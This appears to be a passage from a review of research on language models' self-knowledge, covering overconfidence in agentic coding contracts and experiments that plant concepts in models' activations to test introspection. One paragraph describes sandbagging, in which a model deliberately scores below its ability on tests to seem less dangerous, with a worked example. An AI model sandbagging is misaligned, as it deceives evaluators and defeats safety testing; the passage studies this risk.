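Most models' estimates didn't improve as the models learned more about each problem, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first command.

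The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly became confident on problems they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence on problems they went on to fail kept rising, though more slowly, until confidence separated the two groups less well than at the start. People may also become surer of a repair simply because they have worked on it for a long time. Several Sonnet models discriminated considerably better when they looked back at the submitted repair, so they had some relevant information that their running estimates hadn't reflected.

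Success in this experiment means passing the benchmark's tests. If a test wrongly rejects a good repair, a model that was rightly confident looks overconfident. Faulty tests could inflate the overall gap, but they wouldn't easily explain why it widened during a task.

### Newer models, reasoning models and people

Barkan and colleagues found no general improvement in newer or more capable models. On the short tasks, Claude models became less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better as they became more capable, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. More capable models tended to learn more from failed contracts, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model. On the long tasks, only GPT-4o substantially reduced its overconfidence, and it was also the weakest model at those tasks.

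Reasoning didn't help either. Four of the ten runs on the long tasks used reasoning (o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and in some cases did worse. Models also seemed to do worse with reasoning in the Delegate Game, but Ackerman points out that with reasoning they put almost all their probability on one answer, which leaves little variation for his measure to detect.

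Newer models did improve in Ackerman's games, but that need not conflict with these results. Ackerman measured how closely a model's choices followed its own earlier uncertainty, while Barkan and colleagues measured whether its predictions came true. A model may use its internal signal more fully than its predecessor and still predict no better, if the signal is a poor guide to success.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence in models carrying out multi-step tasks, and reports that models' known preference for their own work doesn't explain it. This supports Barkan and colleagues' main finding but doesn't repeat their contract experiment. No one appears to have published results from either that experiment or Ackerman's games with this year's strongest models.

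Human results on the same games are missing too. Ackerman leaves them to future work, and Barkan and colleagues say that paying people to do the long programming tasks would be very expensive. Running the contract game with programmers would be much cheaper. Until someone does, we can say that models lose money through overconfidence, but not whether they lose more than people would.

### Why some self-knowledge isn't enough

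Liu and colleagues list Ackerman's study among those suggesting that models can do something like metacognition, in contrast to studies that find their confidence judgements poor. Ackerman's results are compatible with those of Barkan and colleagues, although the two conclusions sound like opposites. Barkan and colleagues conclude that models are held back by a lack of awareness of their capabilities.

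As with Gemini's guesses about the sketches, a model's confidence can be fairly sensitive and still far too high. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on a task it will probably solve and 70% on one it will probably fail. Both estimates are above 50%, so it accepts both contracts. A model may also rank tasks only slightly better than chance, as most of Ackerman's correlations suggest. A statistical test can detect that small advantage over hundreds of questions, but it is too small for the model to do better than it would by delegating everything to a good teammate.

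In Nelson's terms, both studies found some monitoring and poor control, for different reasons. In the Delegate Game, the models had a signal of their own uncertainty but gave it too little weight relative to misleading cues and their tendency to answer. In the contract game, their decisions followed their estimates fairly closely, but the estimates were too high.

The second problem is easier to correct from outside the model. A user can record the model's results and then accept only contracts to which it gives, say, at least an 85% chance of success. In the example, the model would then take the first contract and decline the second. But if its estimates barely separate good contracts from bad ones, no threshold will help much.

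Overconfidence also makes some kinds of misbehaviour harder. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, for example to seem less dangerous. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but believes that it can answer 80, including those 60. To score 50, it deliberately fails 30 of the 80 and tries to answer the other 50. It gets about a quarter of those wrong, so it scores around 38. They expect that testers could often detect such a shortfall in current models, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

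## Detecting concepts planted in a language model's activations

Delegation games and contracts show how well a model's choices fit its abilities, but not which internal processes guide those choices. Researchers can study these processes more directly by changing the model's activations and asking whether it detects the change. Because they know what they changed, they can check whether the model's report is accurate.

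In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1, could detect concepts planted in their activations. Anthropic first published the results in October 2025, and they started an argument about whether a model's reports of planted concepts count as introspection, the observation of one's own thinking.

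### How to plant a concept

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. When the text is about bread, some of these numbers tend to rise and others to fall in a characteristic pattern. Researchers treat that pattern as the direction that represents the concept of bread.

To find it, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

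v = h(bread) − average h(other words),

where h is the list of numbers. The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information. Concept injection means adding the result to the activations while the model processes an unrelated text:

new h = h + α × v,

where α is the strength. To take an invented example with only three numbers, suppose that h is (2, 7, 1) for bread and (2, 3, 1) on average for other words. Then v is (0, 4, 0), and injecting it at strength 2 turns activations of (5, 1, 3) into (5, 9, 3).

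Nobody can be certain that v means exactly "bread" to the model. It may also carry associations such as baking or breakfast.

### What the model is asked

Lindsey tells the model in a prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply. The text is the same on every trial, so the model can't use it to tell whether a thought was injected or what the thought is about.

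Lindsey used 50 randomly selected words and had another Claude model judge the replies. To succeed, a model had to say that it detected something, name the concept correctly, and write coherently. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, because an injected concept tends to appear in a model's writing whether or not the model notices it. Anthropic had once injected the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge into a Claude model, which then talked about the bridge incessantly. The model seemed to recognise its obsession only after seeing itself mention the bridge repeatedly (Anthropic, *Signs of introspection in large language models*, 2025), evidence that anyone reading the output also had.

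Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse.

The model usually failed to detect weak injections. Sometimes it denied detecting anything but was clearly affected, as when an injection of "ocean" produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections overwhelmed the model. After one injection of "dust", for example, it reported a faint speck of dust, as though it could see one.

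The 20% figure is probably a little high, because Lindsey tried many layers and strengths, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. The tests are also a poor guide to current models, because Lindsey ran them before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, on models that are now more than a year old.

### False alarms and other explanations

Opus 4.1's 20% success rate is evidence of detection because false alarms were rare. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models that Anthropic had released to customers claimed to detect an injected thought. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, which 100 trials can't rule out, a 20% hit rate would give a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 1.4. So Opus 4.1 had some real sensitivity to injections and a strong tendency to deny them.

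An injection might also just make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hahami and colleagues, who found that this bias explains part of the effect in some yes-or-no tests, but not in harder versions with ten sentences. Lindsey checked for the bias by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered "no", and found that it didn't say "yes" more often.

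The size of the disturbance doesn't explain much either. Opus 4.1 rarely detected random directions, and even at a much greater strength it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey also tested whether the injected concept just makes the model more likely to talk about it, with claiming to detect a thought being the easiest way to bring it up. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was 18%, about the same as before.

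However, the model needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. This makes it doubtful that models often detect unusual internal states in ordinary use.

Training also affects how well models detect injected concepts. Models trained only to predict text, and not yet to act as assistants, had fairly high false-alarm rates. None of them identified injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms.

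### Intended and unintended words

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model was reading a sentence. He then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All nine models did both well above chance, so the injection had not simply replaced the text. Lindsey regards this as proof that the ability exists but not that it is general, since the Opus models seemed to do much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

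A third experiment tested whether models use information about their earlier states without being asked to introspect. Developers can write part of Claude's reply for it, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence about a crookedly hung painting, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the answer "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called the answer an accident.

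He then ran the conversation again, injecting the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, and Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own. In one case it made up an explanation, saying it had been thinking of a short story in which the word "bread" followed a line about a crooked painting. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept made the model disown the word less often. Injecting it after the prefilled reply had no similar effect.

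The model's judgment of the word therefore depended on activations from before the reply as well as on the text of the conversation. It is less clear that the model was consulting an earlier intention. Because "bread" was active while the model read the sentence, the sentence might have seemed partly about bread, which would make the word fit. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which is evidence against the crudest version of this explanation but not against subtler ones.

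The best layer for this experiment was just over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that had worked best in the other two experiments had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect themselves.

Lindsey also tested whether models could control their activations. He told them to copy out a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums, and their activations moved towards the direction for aquariums. When he told them not to think about aquariums, their activations moved less in that direction, but still more than towards the directions for unrelated words. He points out that models may not need introspection to do this.

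### Lindsey's definition

Lindsey calls a model introspectively aware if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** it depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence runs inside the network and not through the model reading its own output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state directly into words.

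The fourth criterion is needed because an answer can meet the other three without it. Suppose an injection makes a model likely to say "love", and someone asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the injection then makes "love" the likely next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the model registered a thought about love before the word came out. Asking whether the model detects anything unusual makes this shortcut harder, because the injection doesn't directly supply the word "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that answers to this question are only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

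The definition is functional, and Anthropic says the results don't show whether Claude is conscious. It says they could suggest a rudimentary form of access consciousness, but even that is unclear.

### Two stricter conditions

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires privileged access and second-order computation. Requiring privileged access rules out reports that anyone could make from the input alone. Second-order computation means the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal representation was manipulated".

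Privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that judges whether a film review is positive is using its internal states, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably and still be no more introspective than a car's oil warning light, which comes on when the pressure drops.

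Singh and colleagues recognise that Lindsey uses a functional definition, but they object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests. In the functional sense, a model that had only a warning signal would still be aware of the change if it used that signal to guide its behaviour.

### Predicting labels drawn from the activations

Singh and colleagues argue that an earlier test by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) fails to establish even the first condition. The test used short first-person sentences, some describing unethical acts, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. Ji-An and colleagues chose a direction in the model's activations and sorted the sentences into two groups by how far each sentence's activations lay along it. They then showed the model sentences labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's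 own activations, they took success as evidence that the model could monitor those activations.

But the labels may also follow from what the sentences say. If the chosen direction separates ethical from unethical behaviour, the model can succeed by classifying sentences according to whether they describe bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before using them to find a direction, so the resulting direction had no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

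Ji-An and colleagues had also used the directions along which activations vary most. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, although they had no access to the later activations from which the labels came.

They found much the same with a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model reads a claim that contradicts what it has learned and then predicts how strongly each of the two rival answers shows up in its activations. For the answer it had originally learned, Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three levels 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the classifier had learned from about 450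 examples and the model from 30, but it does show that much of the information was available in the input.

These results remove the evidence for privileged access but don't show that models lack it. A model might be able to report on meaningful directions but not on arbitrary ones, just as a person can say that she is angry but not which of her neurons are firing. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the test might succeed. Lindsey had raised the same doubt about Ji-An and colleagues' experiment.

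### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other experiments provide better evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues give the most credit to one by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 invented people, for example between refrigerators. The researchers randomly set how much each person cared about each of five features. The models saw thousands of example choices but never these settings.

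Afterwards, the models' statements of how much weight they gave each feature correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Versions without this training couldn't guess the weights, so the trained models must have drawn on something they had learned rather than on common sense. But they may have stored a fact about their preferences during training and retrieved it later, which wouldn't require monitoring their decisions as they made them.

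Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 questions, compares how well models predict their own behaviour and each other's. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models, for example, to predict the word at a given place in their answer, or to identify which of five similar questions had produced a particular answer. The models had to respond without writing out any reasoning, so that they couldn't just produce the answer and inspect it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

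This advantage could arise without a model examining its own internal states. Song and colleagues have argued that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. An identical twin might likewise guess your next remark better than a stranger could, without any access to your mind. Lindsey prefers to call this kind of ability self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states.

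Another task in Introspect-Bench asks a model to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Naphade and colleagues compared this prediction with the model's immediate answer, using a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p gives the probabilities of each choice after reasoning and q is the prediction or the immediate answer. Suppose that a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning, predicts 70%, and chooses A 50% of the time when it answers at once. The distance is about 0.03 for the prediction and 0.19 for the immediate answer, so the model anticipated most of the change. GPT-5.2's predictions were likewise much closer than its immediate answers to what it chose after reasoning.

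Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour. But their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. When that model had to predict its choice, it spread its attention more evenly over the text, and this accounted for about a quarter of the change in its answer. The researchers suspect the more even attention made it consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, asking for a prediction may have improved the model's thinking about the dilemma while prompting little or no thinking about itself.

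### A prompt that imitates an injection

Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access by design, because the text doesn't reveal whether an injection occurred. Singh and colleagues object that, on all of Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are either both true or both false. A model that detects only that something unusual is going on will therefore still give all the right answers.

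They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they leave the activations unchanged. Instead, they begin the prompt by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and must bring it up in every response. They then explain the experiment as usual and ask the model whether the researcher injected a thought.

Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to Claude's activations, so Singh and colleagues used five open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection under any condition. The other four often mistook the prompt for an injection. This table shows how often three of the models reported an injection.

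| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt pushes a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma shows the problem most clearly. It reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt had pushed it towards a concept as when there had been a real injection. On the first two conditions alone, its results look like those of a weaker version of Claude, with no false alarms and a modest detection rate. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern better, but they also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections.

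The models might have done this only because the prompt didn't let them answer that the researcher had manipulated the text. Singh and colleagues therefore added that as a third option, but the models still couldn't reliably tell prompt manipulations from injections. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B labeled real injections as injections 40% of the time and as prompt manipulations 38% of the time.

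Llama 3.1 70B may have been slightly able to tell the two kinds of interference apart. When it reported either kind, it chose "injection" in about 52% of cases after a real injection and 38% after a gaslight prompt. But the results varied so much from concept to concept that the difference may be due to chance.

This experiment weakens the case for introspection, but it has limits. A prompt about sushi presumably makes the concept of sushi unusually active inside the model, so a model that accurately monitored its activations might detect the concept in both conditions. It would then correctly report having the thought but mistake its source. People make a similar mistake when they take an imagined event for a remembered one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could genuinely monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

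A model could also pass the test without introspection by checking whether the prompt contains instructions about sushi. So neither passing nor failing would show whether the model can introspect.

Where the concept is injected may matter too. For Llama 3.1 70B, Singh and colleagues got the best detection by injecting at layer 2, whereas Lindsey's best layer in Claude was two thirds of the way through the network. At layer 2, the model has barely begun to process the words, so an injection there may resemble a change to the text itself. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Claude would confuse the two conditions.

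### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's detection experiment at length on large open models. They found that the models could often detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

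Lindsey saw hints of the same thing. When Opus 4.1 detected a random direction, the words it named followed no pattern. A version of Opus 4 with different training, which often reported planted concepts when there were none, named "apple" and "elephant" most often.

A person who sees movement at the edge of her vision may likewise know that something moved without knowing what it was. If asked, she might guess a cat, because cats are common. Her guess would be weak evidence of what she saw, but her report of movement could still be accurate.

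Lederman and Mahowald show that models can detect a change without identifying it, which fits Singh and colleagues' suspicion that models respond to irregularity in general. Singh and colleagues also ask whether detection itself involves any representation of the model's own states, which is a separate question.

Lindsey's 20% figure includes only trials on which Opus 4.1 named the right concept, so the model had some information about content. But he doesn't find the naming very remarkable, because injecting a concept makes a model likely to talk about it anyway. He finds the initial detection harder to explain.

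### What happens inside the model

A simple explanation for how models detect injected concepts is that they have an anomaly detector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey suggests that part of the network may respond when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. Models were not exposed to injected concepts during training, so such a detector must have developed for another purpose, perhaps to spot inconsistencies in text.

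*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism behind this detection. They again found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and the ability was strongest in models trained to act as assistants. They describe "gate" features late in the network that promote the default answer that nothing has happened. An injection activates earlier features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates. When the injected concept is bread, the features that feed into the evidence carriers include some related to food and others unrelated to the concept.

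Macar and colleagues also tested whether the gates were just part of the model's general tendency to refuse requests. When they removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals, the gates kept their characteristic response to injections.

Zou and colleagues made the task more exact. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected token or "none". They read the answer from the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply, so the model couldn't infer anything from its own writing and no second model had to judge the result. The figures below are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens.

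| Model | Found the right token (chance 10%) | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These rates would be lower for ordinary concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials. Labelling also had a large effect. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. With random directions of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't just finding the token with the biggest disturbance.

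The mechanism again had two parts, both made up of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. One group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported a change. When Zou and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer helped select which token the model reported. When the researchers redirected those heads to a different token, the model most often reported that one instead.

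Singh and colleagues had called for evidence of this kind, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step. It shows that detecting a change and locating it depend partly on separate components, so a single crude response to irregularity is less likely to explain the detections. Zou and colleagues also argue that anomaly detection and introspection are compatible. They say that detecting a change in one's own activations meets Lindsey's criteria for introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and isn't a direct translation of it.

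That doesn't answer Singh and colleagues, who would still call a mechanism with two components a warning light. They suggest further tests for a representation of "my processing is abnormal". It should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and to the abnormality itself rather than just to a cue such as unusually large activations. Researchers could check this by varying the abnormality and the cue separately. The rest of the model should also use the representation for other purposes, such as lowering confidence in an answer.

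### What a model can put into words

All of these tests depend on what a model reports, but a model may be unable to put some of its internal contents into words. Zou and colleagues credit Gurnee and colleagues (2026) with describing which representations a model can verbalise. Such work can help researchers interpret failures, because a model that can't verbalise a concept may fail to report its injection even if part of the network detected it.

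Correctly naming a planted concept, such as bread, doesn't show that a model represents the concept as something active in its own processing, because the model can write about bread whenever bread comes up.

Training can also greatly raise detection rates. Rivera and Africa trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B specifically to detect injections, and Singh and colleagues report that it caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues exclude such models from their own tests because the training may have installed a detector for this one task. As Zou and colleagues note, Rivera and Africa also found that a model trained this way doesn't necessarily resist an injection it detects, so it may report that someone is steering it and still be steered.

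## Telling a planted concept from something seen

The injection experiments so far used models that were reading text. A model that is also processing a picture can make another mistake, which is to name the planted concept correctly but report it as part of the picture. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models for this failure of reality monitoring.

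### One trial from image to report

As in Lindsey's experiment, the prompt warns the model of possible injections, but it adds that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then fills in three fields. SEEN is one word for the main object in the image, INJECTED is yes or no, and THOUGHT is one word for the injected thought.

In one trial with Google's Gemma-3-27B, the picture showed a laptop. The encoder turned it into 256 image tokens, which went through the language model's 62 layers together with the prompt. The researchers did not interfere with this processing. Once the model began its reply, they added the direction for "airplane" at layer 33 for every token it wrote. Gemma wrote that it saw a laptop and that there was an injected thought, "airplane".

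They set the size of the injection relative to the activations:

new h = h + α × |h| × v,

where |h| is the length of the list of activations h, treated as an arrow, and v is the concept's direction, scaled to a length of 1. In the laptop trial, α was 0.2. Gemma's activations at layer 33 have a length of about 45,000, so the injection added about 9,000. Without this scaling, injections at different layers would be hard to compare, because Gemma's unscaled concept directions are about 20 times longer at layer 41 than at layer 21.

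The laptop trial counts as a clean identification, which requires the model to report an injection, name the right concept under THOUGHT, and not name it under SEEN. A word matches if a small language model rates it closer in meaning to the injected concept than to any of the other 149 concepts in the study. This check is lenient and can accept "loyalty" for "dog", so the researchers also scored answers by exact match and with two other models as judges. Gemma's main result stayed between 31% and 35% under every method.

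### Blank images and visible objects

The researchers chose the best layer and strength for each model using 50 of the concepts. For Gemma, these were layer 37 and a strength of α = 0.2. The table shows Gemma's results over all 150 concepts, along with those for injections into the image tokens.

| What the researchers injected | Image | Reported an injection | Clean identification | Reported the concept as seen |
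|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Various | 0.3% | – | – |
| Concept, during the reply | Plain grey | 44.7% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Concept, during the reply | Unrelated object | 15.3% | 2.7% | – |
| Random direction, during the reply | Plain grey | 0% | 0% | – |
| Concept, in the image tokens | Plain grey | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Random direction, in the image tokens | Plain grey | 46% | – | 0% |

With a grey image, Gemma detected injections well, with only three false alarms in 972 trials and a d′ of roughly 2.6. Its clean identification rate was 33% on the 100 concepts not used to choose the layer and strength, so luck in that choice explains little of the result.

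When the picture showed an unrelated object, Gemma usually named the object correctly but rarely identified the injected concept. Real photographs had the same effect, lowering clean identification from 41.7% to 1.9% on a smaller set of concepts. The laptop trial was therefore unusual. Even at layer 33, where a visible object interfered less, Gemma got both the object and the injected concept right in only about 9% of trials.

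Lederman and Mahowald think that models usually name the right concept only because the injection makes them likely to write it. To measure this effect, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated the injections without mentioning injected thoughts, asking only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts.

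That is good evidence that Gemma did more than output the injected word, but it isn't conclusive, because the two prompts call for different kinds of answer. A grey square may bring up one first word so reliably that a modest injection can't displace it.

None of the other models beat its own baseline, though LLaVA couldn't be compared with its baseline because it didn't follow the format of the baseline prompt.

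| Model | Reported an injection | Named the exact concept when asked about thoughts | Named it in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | – |

The comparison is strict, because the middle column requires a clean identification, while the baseline only requires the model to write the word. Qwen3.5-4B produced the concept in a fifth of the baseline trials, so the injection clearly affected what it wrote, but it almost never reported an injection. Qwen3-VL-8B often reported an injection but could rarely name the concept.

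### Why stronger injections are reported as seen

Although the image was plain grey, Gemma listed the injected concept under SEEN more often as the researchers made the injection stronger. The share of trials in which it did so rose from 0% at α = 0.1 to 22.7% at α = 0.2 and 51% at α = 0.4. We might have expected the share to fall, because a stronger injection could be easier to recognise as an injection.

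Part of the reason is probably that the injection acts on every word of the reply, including the one after SEEN. A grey image contains no object to name there instead, so a strong enough injection makes the concept the most likely word. This can happen without Gemma forming anything like a picture.

With strength held constant, changing the wording of the prompt had as large an effect as changing the strength. When the researchers removed the sentence saying that an injected thought is separate from the image, Gemma reported the concept as seen in 65% of trials instead of 23%, and clean identifications fell to 10%. Gemma made no clean identifications when the prompt asked for INJECTED before SEEN. It also made none when the prompt used an introduction adapted from Lindsey, and it listed the concept as seen in 52% of those trials.

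Gemma stopped making clean identifications under the last two prompts, apparently for different reasons. The researchers found a direction in layer 45 that makes Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the injection question, and added it during the reply. With INJECTED first, this raised clean identifications from 0% to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images, so Gemma evidently had the concept available but had not reported it. With the adapted introduction, adding the direction produced more "yes" answers but only 2.7% clean identifications. In about half of those trials, Gemma still listed the concept as seen and seems to have mistaken it for part of the image.

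Gemma and InternVL also made the opposite error, reporting an injected thought when the researchers had injected nothing. With a reworded task prompt, Gemma did this on 93% of pictures. The "thoughts" were associations with the visible object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL did the same with the standard prompt, on 150 of 151 trials without an injection.

The researchers didn't isolate which words in the new prompt caused this. A picture of a dog may well activate the concept of loyalty in the model, so Gemma could have been reporting a concept that was active and wrongly attributing it to the researchers. It could also have filled in the field because the prompt asked for a word. In either case, a "yes" under that prompt isn't evidence of an injection.

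### Where the image suppresses the concept

To find out how a visible object prevents Gemma from reporting an injected one, the researchers replaced the activations of all 256 image tokens with those from the grey image, from a chosen layer onward. Information about the real image could then reach the prompt and reply tokens only in the layers before that one.

Gemma identified the concept in about 33% of trials when the swap came at layer 5 or 15, almost as often as with a grey image throughout, but in fewer than 3% when it came at layer 25 or later. The information that suppresses the report must therefore reach the text between layers 15 and 25, well before the injection at layer 37.

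After a late swap, Gemma reported the injected concept as seen in 69–77% of trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that the early layers had already encoded that an object was present, and that the swap then removed most of the information about what it was and the injected concept took its place. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't directly measure whether Gemma represents an object's presence separately from its identity.

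The result also depends on the choice of layer 37. When the injection was at layer 33, Gemma detected it about as often with an object in view (45%) as with a grey image (49%), although image information had already reached the text by that layer too. But clean identification was only 8% with a grey image, so there was less to suppress. LLaVA's rate rose from 6.7% to 16% with an object in view. The account of layers 15 to 25 therefore applies to one model and one injection layer.

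### Pizzas in a photograph of a zebra

Injecting a concept into the image tokens had a very different effect from injecting it during the reply. For the image-token trials, the researchers derived the direction from pictures of the object rather than from its name. When they injected it in layers 5 to 21, Gemma often reported seeing the object and almost never reported an injection. In one example, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

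Injecting random directions into the image tokens led Gemma to report an injected thought in up to 46% of trials, though that figure comes from an injection four times as strong as the one that made it see objects. So the model can detect that something is wrong in the image tokens, but it seems to treat a meaningful change there as part of the picture.

An experiment on ordinary inputs may help explain this. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 open models a photograph with a mismatched caption and asked what was in one or the other. The best models almost always reported from the right source. When the researchers removed or swapped the markers that label the image and the caption, three strong models remained highly accurate about the photograph but fell to about chance on the caption. The models could evidently recognise image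 content from the activations of its tokens. A direction taken from image tokens and put back into image tokens would share the characteristics of those activations.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then tested whether planted objects affect ordinary descriptions when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. They asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs and planted the concept of an object that wasn't in the picture.

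| Injection | Captions that mentioned the object |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| During the reply, α = 0.2 | 5% |
| During the reply, α = 0.4 | 42% |
| In the image tokens, α = 0.2 | 87% |

The result was very different when Gemma was asked directly whether the object was in the photograph. It wrongly said yes in 7% of cases without an injection and 12–19% with one. Injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction raised that rate by a similar amount. A safety check that used only yes-or-no questions would therefore miss most of these errors.

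The injection also had little effect when the researchers wrote Gemma's answer for it. They showed it a picture, supplied an unrelated word as its answer, and asked whether it had meant that word. Gemma answered no 99% of the time. Injecting the concept beforehand made it answer yes in at most 1.3% of trials, whereas in Lindsey's version the injection often changed Claude's answer. Perhaps Gemma compares a supplied word with the picture, but the injected concept can influence it when it has to produce the word itself.

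### How people confuse imagining with seeing

Strength matters when people make this kind of mistake too. Dijkstra and Fleming expressed their threshold account as a simple model:

total = imagery + stimulus.

In the model, a person judges a pattern to be real if the combined strength of the imagined and real patterns is above 2.5, the average vividness of imagery. Suppose someone imagines stripes with a strength of 2 and a faint real pattern adds 1. If the stripes match, the total is 3 and she judges them to be real. If the real stripes are at right angles to the imagined ones, their strengths aren't added together, and neither exceeds 2.5. Someone whose imagery reaches 3 will report a real pattern even if the screen shows only noise.

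Two earlier experiments by the same group support the idea that imagery adds to sensory evidence. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, showed that people have a lower criterion for reporting a pattern when they are imagining it, and that this isn't because they expect to see it. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection*, argue that imagery itself contributes evidence.

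These descriptions are compatible. A person with a d′ of 1 might report a pattern on 69% of the trials that have one and 31% of those that don't. If imagery adds half a unit of evidence to every trial, the rates become 84% and 50%. Her d′ is still 1, so in the data she just looks more willing to say yes.

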